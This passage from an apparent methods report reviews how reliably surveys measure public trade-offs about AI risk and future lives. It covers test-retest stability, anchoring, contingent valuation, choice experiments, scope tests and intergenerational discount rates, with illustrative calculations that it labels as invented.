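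Three-wave estimates can be imprecise even when people's views change in a way that fits the assumptions. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, they vary widely from sample to sample, especially when views change a lot, and small departures from the third assumption can bias them badly. In one of Valera's examples, 30 high school students answered a set of questions about the environment three times, and the estimated correlation between their underlying attitudes at the first two waves was above 1, which is impossible. Researchers who want to use this method to study views on AI need large samples and preferably more than three waves.

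### What researchers find when they ask again

The largest body of evidence concerns people's willingness to take risks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures from 33 long-running studies. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, others asked how often they did risky things such as drinking or smoking, and a third kind gave them a task, usually a choice between gambles.

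Bagaïni and colleagues, like Heise, separated measurement error from real change. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for people's descriptions of themselves, 0.60 for reports of how often they did risky things, and 0.25 for the tasks. So about three-quarters of the differences between people's results on a typical task were noise. Reliability for the reports of risky behaviour ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters, presumably because people find it easier to say how much they smoke.

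The measures also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average and at about 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds. Noise can't explain correlations this low. If a self-description and a task with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 captured the same trait, they should correlate at about √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that the measures' reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. A person can sincerely describe herself as cautious for twenty years and still choose the riskier gamble. Similarly, people's worry about AI could be very stable and still poorly predict what they would give up to make it safer.

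Moral dilemmas are closer to this report's questions because they set some lives against others. In one online experiment, 288 people, nearly all of them British, used a seven-point scale to judge six dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. They judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. The average correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66. On a typical dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Those who crossed made a large change, averaging three and a half points.

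Some people might have changed their minds for good reasons, after thinking or talking about the dilemmas. To check, the researchers brought 241 participants back for a third round. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, which we wouldn't expect if they had reached a new, considered view. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about 17% of the changes between the first two rounds. A week is a short time, and questions about lives in the distant future are less familiar than these dilemmas, so answers to them could easily be less stable.

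Moral judgements also vary with the method used to elicit them. In six studies with 719 people, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people could reverse their judgement of which of two actions was morally better when the task changed. This resembles the reversal in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers have to give both versions of a question to the same people to find out how many change their answers with the wording. If 60% of one group supports a pause under one wording and 50% of another group supports it under an equivalent wording, anywhere from 10% to 90% of people could answer the two versions differently. Most polling experiments use separate groups, so they measure the change in the average answer but not how many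 people are inconsistent.

Researchers seldom collect the data needed to test this. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues note in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that surveys meant to help build ethical AI systems typically ask each person about their moral preferences only once. Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2026) write in *The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* that the large panel studies, which follow the same people for years, have rarely covered how individuals use and evaluate AI. Our World in Data likewise describes most surveys of opinion on AI as snapshots.

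Some repeated surveys now exist, but most published results are averages. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* compares four polls of Americans between August 2023 and January 2026, a period when concern about the risks of AI rose in every age group. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives answers to the same core questions from about 1,300 US adults in February and March and about 1,300 in June and July. These figures show how far the public as a whole moved, but not whether a few people moved in one direction or many moved in both.

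Studies that follow individuals mostly measure attitudes to AI as a product or a technology. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year. Average positive attitudes to AI rose from 3.84 to 3.90, then fell to 3.65. Average motivation to use AI also fell between the last two waves, but differences in motivation between people remained stable, so people largely kept their rank within the group. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three waves and found that those who consistently trusted political institutions, especially the European Union, were more positive about AI. Some people's views of AI may therefore be as steady as their trust in institutions, even if they haven't thought much about AI.

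Panels have their own weaknesses. Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, describes a US panel on perceptions of AI that began in late 2024 with 1,007 people and had 434 left by its sixth wave. Those who stay are probably more interested in AI than those who leave, and Converse found more stable answers among people who cared about an issue. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that repeated questions about a subject prompt people to reflect on it. If so, a panel's views on AI could also grow firmer than the public's because of the interviews.

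### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Even if a researcher overcame all these problems and found that people's valuations were consistent with one another and lasted for months, the valuations could still be arbitrary.

In experiments that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2003, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then named the most they would pay. Students with higher digits named higher prices, although the digits had nothing to do with the products. Yet their prices were orderly, in that nearly everyone priced a rare wine above an ordinary one.

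In other experiments, students named the payment they would want for listening to unpleasant noises. An arbitrary first figure, or *anchor*, raised or lowered their demands, and it continued to affect what they asked for later noises. They also asked for more money when a noise lasted longer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. The students knew which noises were worse and roughly by how much, but they had no settled idea of how much money to ask for, so they relied on the anchor.

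The same thing could happen in a survey about AI. Imagine that a researcher asks half her respondents whether they would pay $20 a year for inspections of AI companies, and asks the other half whether they would pay $500. She then has everyone name the most they would pay for inspections that cut the risk of catastrophe by different amounts. The invented averages are:

| First figure mentioned | Small cut in risk | Medium cut | Large cut |
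|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30 | $45 | $60 |
| $500 | $200 | $300 | $400 |

Both groups offer more for larger cuts, and in the same proportions. If people remember their figures and repeat them next month, the test-retest correlation will also be high. A researcher who used only one anchor would therefore have good reason to think she had measured what people would pay. She would have to vary the anchor to discover that one group's offers are almost seven times as large as the other's.

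Such answers still contain some information. Both groups in the table think a large cut is worth twice as much as a small one, and that ratio might reflect their real values. People's ranking of causes of death also held when the standard of comparison changed. Stability across anchors is the evidence to look for, and comparisons are more likely to show it than amounts.

### Whether practice can replace experience

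People's preferences for familiar goods seem to settle. A first-time parent shopping for a stroller doesn't know whether to want a heavy, stable one or a light one that is easy to steer, while a parent who has pushed a heavy one for two years has no doubt. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tried to find out whether preferences stabilize through the effort of deciding, the act of choosing, or living with the result.

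Hoeffler and Ariely tested 84 students with unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points a listener earned. Some students read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others made easy choices, in which one option was the same noise for fewer points, and the rest made hard choices with real trade-offs. All the students then made 45 hard choices among new noises, hearing each noise they chose, and finally rated the noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose a noise but later rated it below the alternative.

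Violations became less frequent over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices, which showed no significant trend. Hoeffler and Ariely took this to mean that hard choices had already stabilised that group's preferences. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the groups' total numbers of violations did not differ significantly. The groups differed more clearly in confidence, which was highest among students who had started with easy choices and lowest among those who had started with hard ones. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to stability. Someone who has only considered whether AI should be safe may feel very certain of her views until she is asked what she would give up for that safety.

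Another of their experiments is more relevant to extinction, because the participants never experienced the outcomes of their choices. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens that differed in price, power and capacity, and then rated all the ovens. They received no oven and no penalty for inconsistency. Violations fell from 60% of choices in the first half to 49% in the second, and the students also chose faster and grew more confident about how much each feature mattered.

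This is only mildly encouraging. Someone choosing at random among three ovens would contradict their ratings about two-thirds of the time. The students began barely better than that, and they still contradicted their ratings in about half of their later choices. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, so they would have matched the ratings better even if the students' preferences had merely been drifting.

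Practice with hard trade-offs is the most plausible substitute for experience of an outcome that nobody can live through. A researcher could have people choose repeatedly between, say, a three-year pause that delays a cancer drug and cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, and a licensing scheme that delays nothing and cuts the risk to 1.8%. People already give things up for later generations, for instance by saving for their grandchildren. That may give them a settled view that descendants matter, but it involves a few people they know or expect to know, and gives no practice in weighing a million present lives against a billion future ones.

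People could answer a dozen such choices consistently and still be relying on an arbitrary anchor. To test for this, the researcher could give different groups different anchors, let them all practise, and question them again some weeks later without reminding them of their earlier answers. If the groups ended up with similar trade-offs, practice would have partly substituted for experience. If each group stayed near its own anchor, the researcher's choice of anchors would have produced the preferences she measured, even if people repeated their answers consistently.

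## Methods for measuring trade-offs

The method a researcher chooses can affect the trade-offs people report as much as the anchor does. Suppose a legislature can afford only one of two AI policies. One makes hospitals test AI systems before using them, which would save 1,000 lives this year. The other pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which would save some number of lives 100 years from now. A researcher could ask people to rate each policy, give the number of future lives that would make the two equally valuable, choose once between them, say how much they would pay, or make a series of choices.

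### Rating scales

Respondents score each policy, say from 0 to 6 for importance, and the researcher averages the scores. To compare policies by their average scores, the researcher has to assume that people use the scale in the same way and that a step from 3 to 4 means as much as a step from 5 to 6.

Ratings are quick and fairly precise. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged 37 public problems. Differences between the problems accounted for 8% to 16% of the variation in ratings, but only 4% of the variation in the amounts people said they would pay.

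However, ratings don't show how much of one thing people would give up for another. Someone who scores one policy 6 and the other 3 hasn't said that a present life is worth two later ones. People also rate a thing against others of its kind, so they call a bald eagle big and a compact car small. In another experiment at the museum, people who rated damage to coral reefs before seeing any other problem gave it 3.78 for importance, while those who started with a bone marrow cancer among the elderly gave the cancer 3.24. When each problem came second, and people had both in mind, the reefs scored 3.62 and the cancer 4.26. A respondent who rates AI on its own may be comparing it with other technologies, and might rate it below cancer if she had to consider both.

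### Matching

In matching, the researcher asks directly for the exchange rate between present and future lives. The respondent reads that hospital testing would save 1,000 lives now, then says how many lives the research would have to save in 100 years to be equally good. If she says 5,000, she counts one present life as equal to five later ones. Health researchers use a version called the *person trade-off*, in which they ask, for example, how many people would have to be cured of deafness for that to be as good as saving ten people from death.

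The method assumes that such a number exists and that the respondent can find it. One test is whether her rates multiply. If she says that saving a life is as good as curing ten people of blindness, and that curing one person of blindness is as good as curing ten of a bad knee, then saving a life should be as good as curing 100 bad knees. People's answers often fail this test.

Answers to matching questions also vary so widely that the result can depend heavily on how the researcher averages them, even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose five people answer the AI question with 1,000, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The mean is 203,400, which implies that a present life is worth about 203 later ones. The median is 5,000, which implies that it is worth 5. If the researcher first converts each answer into the weight of a later life (1, 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.001) and then averages the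 weights, a present life is worth about 2.2 later ones.

### Single choices

People find it easier to choose between saving 1,000 lives now and 3,000 in 100 years than to say how many future lives are worth one present life. But a single choice only sets a limit on that number. Someone who chooses the present lives values each more than three future ones, though her choice doesn't show how much more.

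To estimate an exchange rate, the researcher gives each group a different number of later lives. If 70% choose the present lives over 3,000 later ones, 50% over 5,000 and 35% over 10,000, the median rate is five later lives per present life. This assumes that the groups are alike and that people weigh both numbers, which many respondents seem not to have done in the road safety study. If respondents here simply favour whoever is alive now, the share choosing the present lives will barely fall from 70% as the number of later lives rises, and the researcher will learn which policy they prefer but not their exchange rate.

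### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. In a *contingent valuation* survey, respondents read about a public programme and either name that sum or say whether they would vote for the programme at a stated price. The method matters most for things people value without using or buying, such as a remote wilderness. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle et al., 2017) states that surveys of this kind are the only known way to put a money value on such things.

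When respondents vote, the researcher offers different prices to different groups and plots the share who say yes at each price. The area under that curve is the average willingness to pay. The calculation works well if hardly anyone accepts the highest price. In an oil-spill survey reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), however, 34% agreed to pay $1,000, although only 3% of those who named their own sum offered that much. When so many people still say yes, the average depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about prices nobody was offered. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that two analysts using standard techniques on the same data could, at the extreme, produce estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude.

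Economists also use willingness to pay to calculate the *value of a statistical life*:

value of a statistical life = payment / reduction in the risk of death

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $80 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $8 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $8 million. Economists also estimate this value from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. It is a rate for small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. It mostly reflects what people pay to protect themselves, whereas paying to save lives in 100 years protects only others.

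### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary, so that the researcher can estimate the weight of each feature. One choice between two AI policies might look like this:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved this year | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Lives saved in 100 years | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Yearly cost to each household | $100 | $120 |

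The researcher assumes that each policy has a value V to the respondent:

V = β₁ × N + β₂ × F + β₃ × C

where N is the number of lives saved now, in thousands, F is the number saved in 100 years, in thousands, and C is the cost in dollars. The β coefficients are the weights she wants to find. People don't always choose the policy with the higher V, because they make mistakes and care about things the table leaves out. The *logit* model treats these influences as random, with a particular distribution, and gives the probability of choosing A as

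P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

A computer then finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose they are 0.50 for N, 0.10 for F and −0.01 for C. Policy A's value is 2.0 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, and policy B's is 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.5, so the model predicts that 67% of people will choose A.

To find the exchange rate, imagine that a policy saves 1,000 fewer people now. Its value falls by β₁, or 0.50. Each additional 1,000 lives in 100 years adds β₂, or 0.10, so the policy needs 5,000 of them to make up the loss:

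later lives per present life = β₁ / β₂ = 0.50 / 0.10 = 5

Researchers can elicit the same number directly with a matching question. If two policies cost the same and one saves 1,000 people now, the average respondent should say that the other must save 5,000 people 100 years from now to be equally good.

Dividing by the cost weight instead gives willingness to pay. A household would pay β₁ / −β₃, or $50 a year, for each 1,000 present lives, and $10 for each 1,000 later ones. In a country of 130 million households, that comes to $6.5 million for a present life and $1.3 million for a later one.

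The rate of five equals a discount on lives of about 1.6% a year, because 1.016 to the power of 100 is roughly five. But the rate doesn't show why people count later lives for less. Some may care less about future people. Others may doubt that anyone can predict who will be alive to save in 100 years, and so mentally reduce the 12,000.

Random error distorts the ratios between weights less than it distorts a single answer. If people chose twice as erratically, all three weights would halve and their ratios would stay the same. But if β₂ is known only to lie between 0.02 and 0.18, the exchange rate could be anything from 2.8 to 25. An average rate may also match no individual's preferences. A rate near five could come from a public in which a few people count all lives equally and the rest give later lives no weight. Johnston and colleagues recommend that analysts allow for such differences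 between people.

The formula for V also assumes that every additional 1,000 lives adds the same amount, and that people trade features off against one another. Many respondents simplify the choice instead. If someone always picks the policy that saves more people now, her answers don't contain an exchange rate, but the model will still estimate one from them. More complicated tables make this worse, and Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that the most statistically efficient designs can make choices harder and people's answers less consistent.

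### The birds and the test of scope

The value people state for a programme should rise with the amount of good it does. Researchers call this *scope sensitivity*, and its best-known test followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Alaska was expected to seek damages for harm to places most Americans would never visit. Only surveys could put a value on that harm, and Exxon hired Desvousges's team to study whether such surveys worked.

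Shoppers at two malls near Atlanta read that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that covering the ponds would save them. They then wrote down the most their household would pay. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of birds:

| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

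The study had about 285 answers to each version, and the sums varied widely, so it could have missed a modest increase. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with people paying up to $37 more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, which would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds.

After the spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on contingent valuation. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) called insensitivity to scope perhaps the most important internal argument against the method. But the panel noted that the bird study's questionnaires also described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may have thought of both as tiny.

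The panel concluded that a careful survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". It recommended long personal interviews, a vote at a stated price, reminders of what else the money could buy, and the more conservative option when the design was in doubt. It would treat a survey as unreliable if the answers varied too little with the size of the damage.

Richard Carson, who had led Alaska's survey of the damage, blamed poor questionnaires. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he cited more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, though critics had claimed that few existed. He also re-examined Kahneman's much-cited finding that people in Toronto would pay "only slightly" more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Kahneman's graph showed a difference of about 50%.

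Carson points out that respondents may not believe that two programmes differ in the way the researcher intends. A sensible person who reads in a survey that buying a habitat will protect two of its five endangered species may assume that it will protect all five. Similarly, a respondent who reads that AI inspections would prevent a disaster killing a million people may assume that they would also prevent one killing a billion, and so offer the same sum to prevent either.

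By 2017, Johnston and colleagues considered it largely established that surveys can detect differences in scope. Researchers still disagree about how large those differences should be. Carson argues that, without strong assumptions, economic theory predicts only their direction, since people may care less about each additional bird saved. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the differences are too small for this to explain. In a study of cancer risk from chlorinated water, for instance, people would pay $3.78 to avoid a small risk and $15.23 to avoid one 600 times as large, which works out to only about 65% more for each tenfold increase in risk. The payments rose with the risk, as theory predicts, but using them to estimate the value of avoiding a much larger risk would rely almost entirely on how insensitive people are to its size.

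People respond more to numbers when they see several of them, as in a choice experiment, but they often still treat quantity as one more feature whose effect is added to the others. Kahneman and colleagues found that a steeper fall in an animal's population raised people's concern by about the same amount whether or not the species was popular. If people had valued each animal, the steeper fall should have raised concern more for the popular species. The Arrow panel advised against asking each respondent about several sizes, because the comparison could make the answers differ without making them realistic. So if choices in the AI experiment vary with the number of lives, that is weaker evidence than a difference between groups that each saw one number.

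### Whether people would really pay

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. The Arrow panel described a Norwegian study in which people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. In Montana, more people said they would donate to keep water in two rivers than actually donated, although those who donated gave about as much as the others said they would.

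Johnston and colleagues doubt that such experiments are conclusive, because few gave people a good reason to answer truthfully. Someone who wants an organisation to start collecting donations may exaggerate how much she would give, knowing that she can let others pay later. Studies that compare surveys with real votes don't always find a bias.

Their preferred remedy is *consequentiality*, which means that respondents think their answers might affect a decision and that they will have to pay if the programme goes ahead. They recommend asking one yes-or-no question about a compulsory payment, such as a tax. Someone who wants the programme at that price then has no reason to say no. Most choice experiments ask several questions, which produces more data but may lead people to answer strategically. The researcher should also ask people afterwards whether they believed the survey mattered. In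 an AI survey, she could honestly tell them that legislators will see the results, but she could say that a tax depends on the results only if it does.

If respondents take an imaginary tax too lightly, the cost weight in the AI example will be too close to zero and willingness to pay will be too high. This error would not affect the exchange rate between present and later lives, which doesn't use the cost weight. But the exchange rate has a similar problem. Nobody will die as a result of the choice, so a respondent can favour distant generations and feel generous without having to face the patients she has left unprotected.

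Some people also give *protest answers*, which reject the terms of the question. For example, they may refuse to pay for cleaning up oil because they think the oil company should do it. Many respondents would surely say the same about AI companies. Suppose 70 of 100 people would pay an average of $60 for inspections, 10 offer nothing because they don't want inspections, and 20 offer nothing because they think the companies should pay. Including the 20 protesters gives an average of $42, and excluding them gives $52.50. Johnston and colleagues found no agreed rule for handling such answers, and recommend that researchers ask people for their reasons and show how the treatment of protest answers changes the result. Excluding the 20 also discards their view about who should pay.

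### Do payments express attitudes?

Kahneman and colleagues think that better surveys won't fix contingent valuation, because stated payments express feelings rather than preferences. People who read about oil-soaked birds, for example, have an emotional reaction, and they have to express its strength in dollars when asked what they would pay.

Asking people how much they would pay has been compared with experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of sounds without a standard to guide them. People agree fairly well about which sounds are louder, and by what ratio. But one person may use numbers around 5 and another numbers around 500, which doesn't mean that the second person hears better. If dollar answers work in the same way, differences in how much people offer may be largely arbitrary. In some studies, the amounts people said they would pay had little or no relation to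 their income.

In the study of 37 public problems, separate groups expressed their views as payments, political support, importance ratings or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The correlations between the four rankings were 0.76 to 0.87. Each ranking's reliability was only 0.85 to 0.90, so the questions seemed to measure nearly the same thing.

This evidence is less damaging than it looks. People with ordinary preferences would also pay more for the programmes they considered important, so the rankings would agree on either account. The reversals are harder for an economist to explain. In pairs of one environmental and one public health problem, only 41% of the people who offered different sums offered more for the health problem. When only one programme could continue, 66% of another group chose the health one.

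Carson replies that economists don't need to know why someone wants a thing. If a woman would pay $30 for the moral satisfaction of saving birds, the programme is worth $30 to her. That is a good answer if she really would pay and her satisfaction comes from saving the birds. If any good cause would give her the same satisfaction for the same $30, a legislator can learn almost nothing from her answer about how much she values the birds, and adding up her answers to fifty such surveys would greatly exaggerate what she would give in total.

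Johnston and colleagues add that people also behave inconsistently in shops, yet economists still use market prices. But shoppers give up real money, even when they pay too much. Kahneman and colleagues accept that someone could apply their account to hypothetical payments and keep the standard theory for decisions with real consequences.

The two sides disagree less about comparisons than about amounts. Kahneman and colleagues think that dollar answers from a large sample can rank problems about as well as ratings do, once the analyst corrects for differences in how people use the scale. The Arrow panel reported that market researchers predict relative demand better than absolute demand, and suggested that surveys compare new oil spills with a few standard ones. A survey that ranks AI inspections above a licensing scheme therefore deserves more trust than one that values inspections at $42.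 An exchange rate of five later lives to one present life is also a comparison, but it is a stronger claim than a ranking because it specifies how much more people value one than the other.

### Why extinction strains every method

Each method reaches a limit when the harm is human extinction. On a scale from 0 to 6, respondents may give 6 to a war that kills half of humanity and have no higher score left for extinction. When asked how many present deaths would be as bad as extinction, some will say that no number would be. Willingness to pay is limited by what people have. Most would also be paying partly to save their own lives and their children's, so a researcher can't tell how much of the payment, if any, is for later generations.

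Using choice experiments to value all future lives would require an enormous extrapolation. If Ben, the hypothetical respondent who expected ten trillion future people, applied the weight of 0.10 per 1,000 later lives to all of them and divided the total by the cost weight, he would conclude that the average household would pay $100 billion a year to protect them. This absurd figure results from assuming that the straight line the researcher fitted to choices involving thousands of lives also holds for trillions.

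A scope test can't settle what people mean either, because no larger case exists to compare with extinction, and comparisons with smaller disasters are ambiguous. If people would pay no more to prevent extinction than to prevent the deaths of 99% of humanity, they may be ignoring the numbers, as the shoppers in Atlanta apparently did when asked about birds. Or they may think that nobody loses by never being born, so extinction is worse only by the additional 1% of deaths. A nearly flat response could therefore be a considered moral view here, although a flat response counts against the survey when the subject is birds. The researcher could instead vary how much a policy reduces the probability of extinction, but people handle small probabilities badly.

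Nobody can enforce a deal in which people pay for survival itself. If a government taxes people to cover oil ponds but leaves the ponds uncovered, voters can see this and demand their money back. After extinction there would be nobody to refund, and if humanity survives, nobody will be able to show that the programme was the reason. A government can make a tax for AI inspections compulsory, but respondents still have to trust that the inspections would reduce the risk as much as promised, and many will substitute their own guess.

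The Arrow panel's approach to delayed benefits doesn't suit risks to future generations well. The panel thought respondents should value a single year of environmental damage and leave the discounting to experts, which is reasonable when a beach takes three years to recover. Over a century, the discount rate largely determines the answer, so experts who choose the rate also settle much of what the survey was supposed to ask the public. A life 100 years away counts as much as a life today at a rate of 0%, about a fifth as much at 1.6% and about a nineteenth as much at 3%.

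The panel also proposed checking surveys against real referendums, which could work for particular AI policies. If a state held a vote on a tax to fund inspections, researchers could survey voters beforehand and see how well their answers predicted the result. This would test whether people vote to pay for inspections when they say they would, but it would not show how much of their support came from concern for future generations.

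## How much weight people give to future lives

Survey results differ widely on how much people value later generations. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, found that the median American treated saving one life today as equivalent to saving about 45 lives in 100 years. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, asked people in Britain to choose between policies that would save lives over three generations, and only 13% chose the one that did the most for their own generation. Much of the gap comes from differences between the questions, though preferences may also differ between the two countries and decades.

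### One life now or 45 in a century

Cropper and colleagues surveyed over 3,000 people by telephone in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one that would save 100 people from dying of pollution this year and one that would save 200 people from dying of it 25 years from now. The interviewer then asked again with a different number of later lives, raising it for people who had chosen the present programme and lowering it for the rest. Different groups heard different numbers and dates.

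For each delay, the researchers estimated how many later lives the median respondent considered as good as one life today:

| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% |

The *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which a later benefit is counted for less than an equal earlier one. If someone discounts at a constant rate δ, a life saved T years from now is worth e^(−δT) of a life saved today. So N later lives equal one present life when N × e^(−δT) = 1, which gives

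δ = ln(N) / T

For 45 lives in 100 years, that is 3.81 / 100, or 3.8% a year.

The rate at which people discounted future lives fell from about 17% to under 4% as the delay grew. Estimates for later centuries therefore depend heavily on whether the rate is assumed to stay constant or keep falling. At a constant 3.8%, one life today would equal about 185 million lives in 500 years. Cropper and colleagues also fitted a curve on which the rate keeps falling, and the number of future lives equal to one life today grows roughly as T^0.8, where T is the delay in years. That curve gives about 40 lives at 100 years, close to the survey result, but only about 144 at 500 years. Respondents weren't asked about a 500-year delay, so we can't tell from their answers which figure is more accurate.

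Even the figure of 45 is uncertain. It comes from a survey of 442 people in Maryland, 47% of whom preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 7,000 in 100 years. If another 4% of respondents had done the same, the median would have been above 70, by an amount the survey could not measure. At the other extreme, about 10% preferred to save lives later even when that meant saving fewer. The median falls between these two groups, so it may describe the views of very few respondents.

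Much of the discounting also applies to people who are already alive. For the Maryland respondents, matching one life saved today took six lives saved 25 years later, and about seven times that number 100 years later. Anyone older than 25 at the 25-year point was already alive at the time of the interviews. Respondents were therefore giving less weight to many of their own contemporaries because the rescue would come later.

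The survey passed one important test. Separate groups heard different numbers, and the share choosing the later programme rose with the number of lives it saved, unlike the payments for birds in the Atlanta mall study. But this was true only because Cropper and colleagues had removed almost all detail from the question. In written trials, they had described actual environmental programmes, such as burning or burying hazardous waste, and the later programme was no more popular when it saved more lives. People's answers depended mainly on other things, such as their dislike of incinerators. A question about pausing AI to save later lives could easily fail in the same way, because many people have strong feelings about AI and government controls.

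### Frederick's other questions

Frederick (*Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, 2003) gave 401 people different versions of a survey about saving present and future lives. He found that the discount rate depended greatly on the question, and that many formats showed no preference for present generations. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (*How to measure time preferences*, 2013) list his seven formats as choice, matching, rating, "total", "sequence", "equity" and "context".

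Matching questions produced lower discount rates than choice questions. Frederick suggested that a respondent asked to choose between saving 100 lives now and 200 later may infer that later lives are supposed to count for less, since "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". A matching question leaves the number blank, so a respondent who values present and future lives equally can write 100.

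Answers to matching questions also depend on which amount people have to supply, as Frederick and Read found when they asked about money. When people named the sum in 30 years that would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 15% a year. When they named the sum today that would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, which implies 2.3%. Hardisty and colleagues compared choice and matching for sums of money delayed by up to 50 years. They found that matching gave people fewer hints, but choices better predicted whether people smoked or paid off their credit cards. There is no similar behaviour to check answers about lives a century away against.

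In another of Frederick's formats, described by Graham and colleagues, people chose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in their own generation, while the other would save 100 in their generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. People preferred the even split by 80% to 20%.

People can choose the even split without counting the three generations equally. Suppose a woman counts each generation half as much as the one before, but thinks that the first hundred lives saved in any generation matter more than the third hundred. We can model this by taking the square root of the number of lives saved in each generation before applying her weights. The programme that saves 300 lives in her own generation then scores √300, or about 17.3, and the even split, which saves 100 in each, scores 10 + 5 + 2.5, or 17.5. She therefore chooses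 the even split, even though she gives her grandchildren's generation only a quarter of the weight she gives her own.

People also like even splits when no later generation is involved. In *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020) had 101 students rate different ways of saving the same number of people over three years. In one version, a programme could save 24 people this year, 24 people two years from now, or eight people each year. The students tended to favour spreading the lives out, which someone who simply discounts later lives would not do. Some of Frederick's 80% may also have preferred an even split, whatever weight they gave to their grandchildren's lives.

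The even split shows that most respondents refused to give everything to their own generation. Cropper's question shows that about half would refuse to let 100 people die now to save several thousand in a century. These results are compatible, since the same person could make both choices.

### Three generations in Britain

Graham and colleagues improved on Frederick's study by surveying nearly 10,000 people, drawn at random from British addresses, and by offering three policies instead of two. Interviewers visited people at home and showed them a card listing the policies. Each policy would cost the same and run for 30 years.

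The first version included an equal split. Most people chose it, and the researchers worried that it had attracted them merely by looking fair. They therefore replaced it, for a new sample, with a policy that saved more lives in each successive generation:

| Millions of lives saved in your own, your children's and your grandchildren's generation | Chosen in first version | Chosen in second version |
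|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 and 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 0, 3 and 3 | 26% | 22% |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 54% | not offered |
| 1, 2 and 3 | not offered | 51% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% |

Every policy saves six million people. Someone who gives later lives even slightly less weight, and who cares only about the weighted total, should choose the first policy in both versions. Few people did, which is good evidence against that simple account of what the British public wants. The result does not measure how many earlier lives people would trade for later ones, because nobody had to accept fewer lives saved in total for the sake of a later generation.

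At first sight, the rise from 13% to 23% looks like another case of people changing their ranking with the question. Yet the researchers had changed the options, and a person with a fixed ranking can choose differently when her favourite is no longer available. Take Grace, who counts lives in her children's generation at 95% of those in her own and lives in her grandchildren's at 90%. She also cares about spreading lives out, which we can again represent with square roots. Her scores are:

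- 4.03 for the equal split;
- 3.98 for the policy that favours her own generation;
- 3.90 for the policy that saves more lives in each successive generation;
- 3.20 for the policy that saves nobody in her own generation.

Grace chooses the equal split in the first version and the policy favouring her own generation in the second, though none of her views have changed.

The other figures also fit a public with fixed rankings. Suppose 10 of the 54 people in every hundred who chose the equal split had Grace's second choice, and the other 44 preferred the policy weighted towards later generations. If a few people who had chosen to save nobody in their own generation and a few who had been undecided also moved to that policy, the totals come out about right. Different people answered each version, so we can't check whether this happened.

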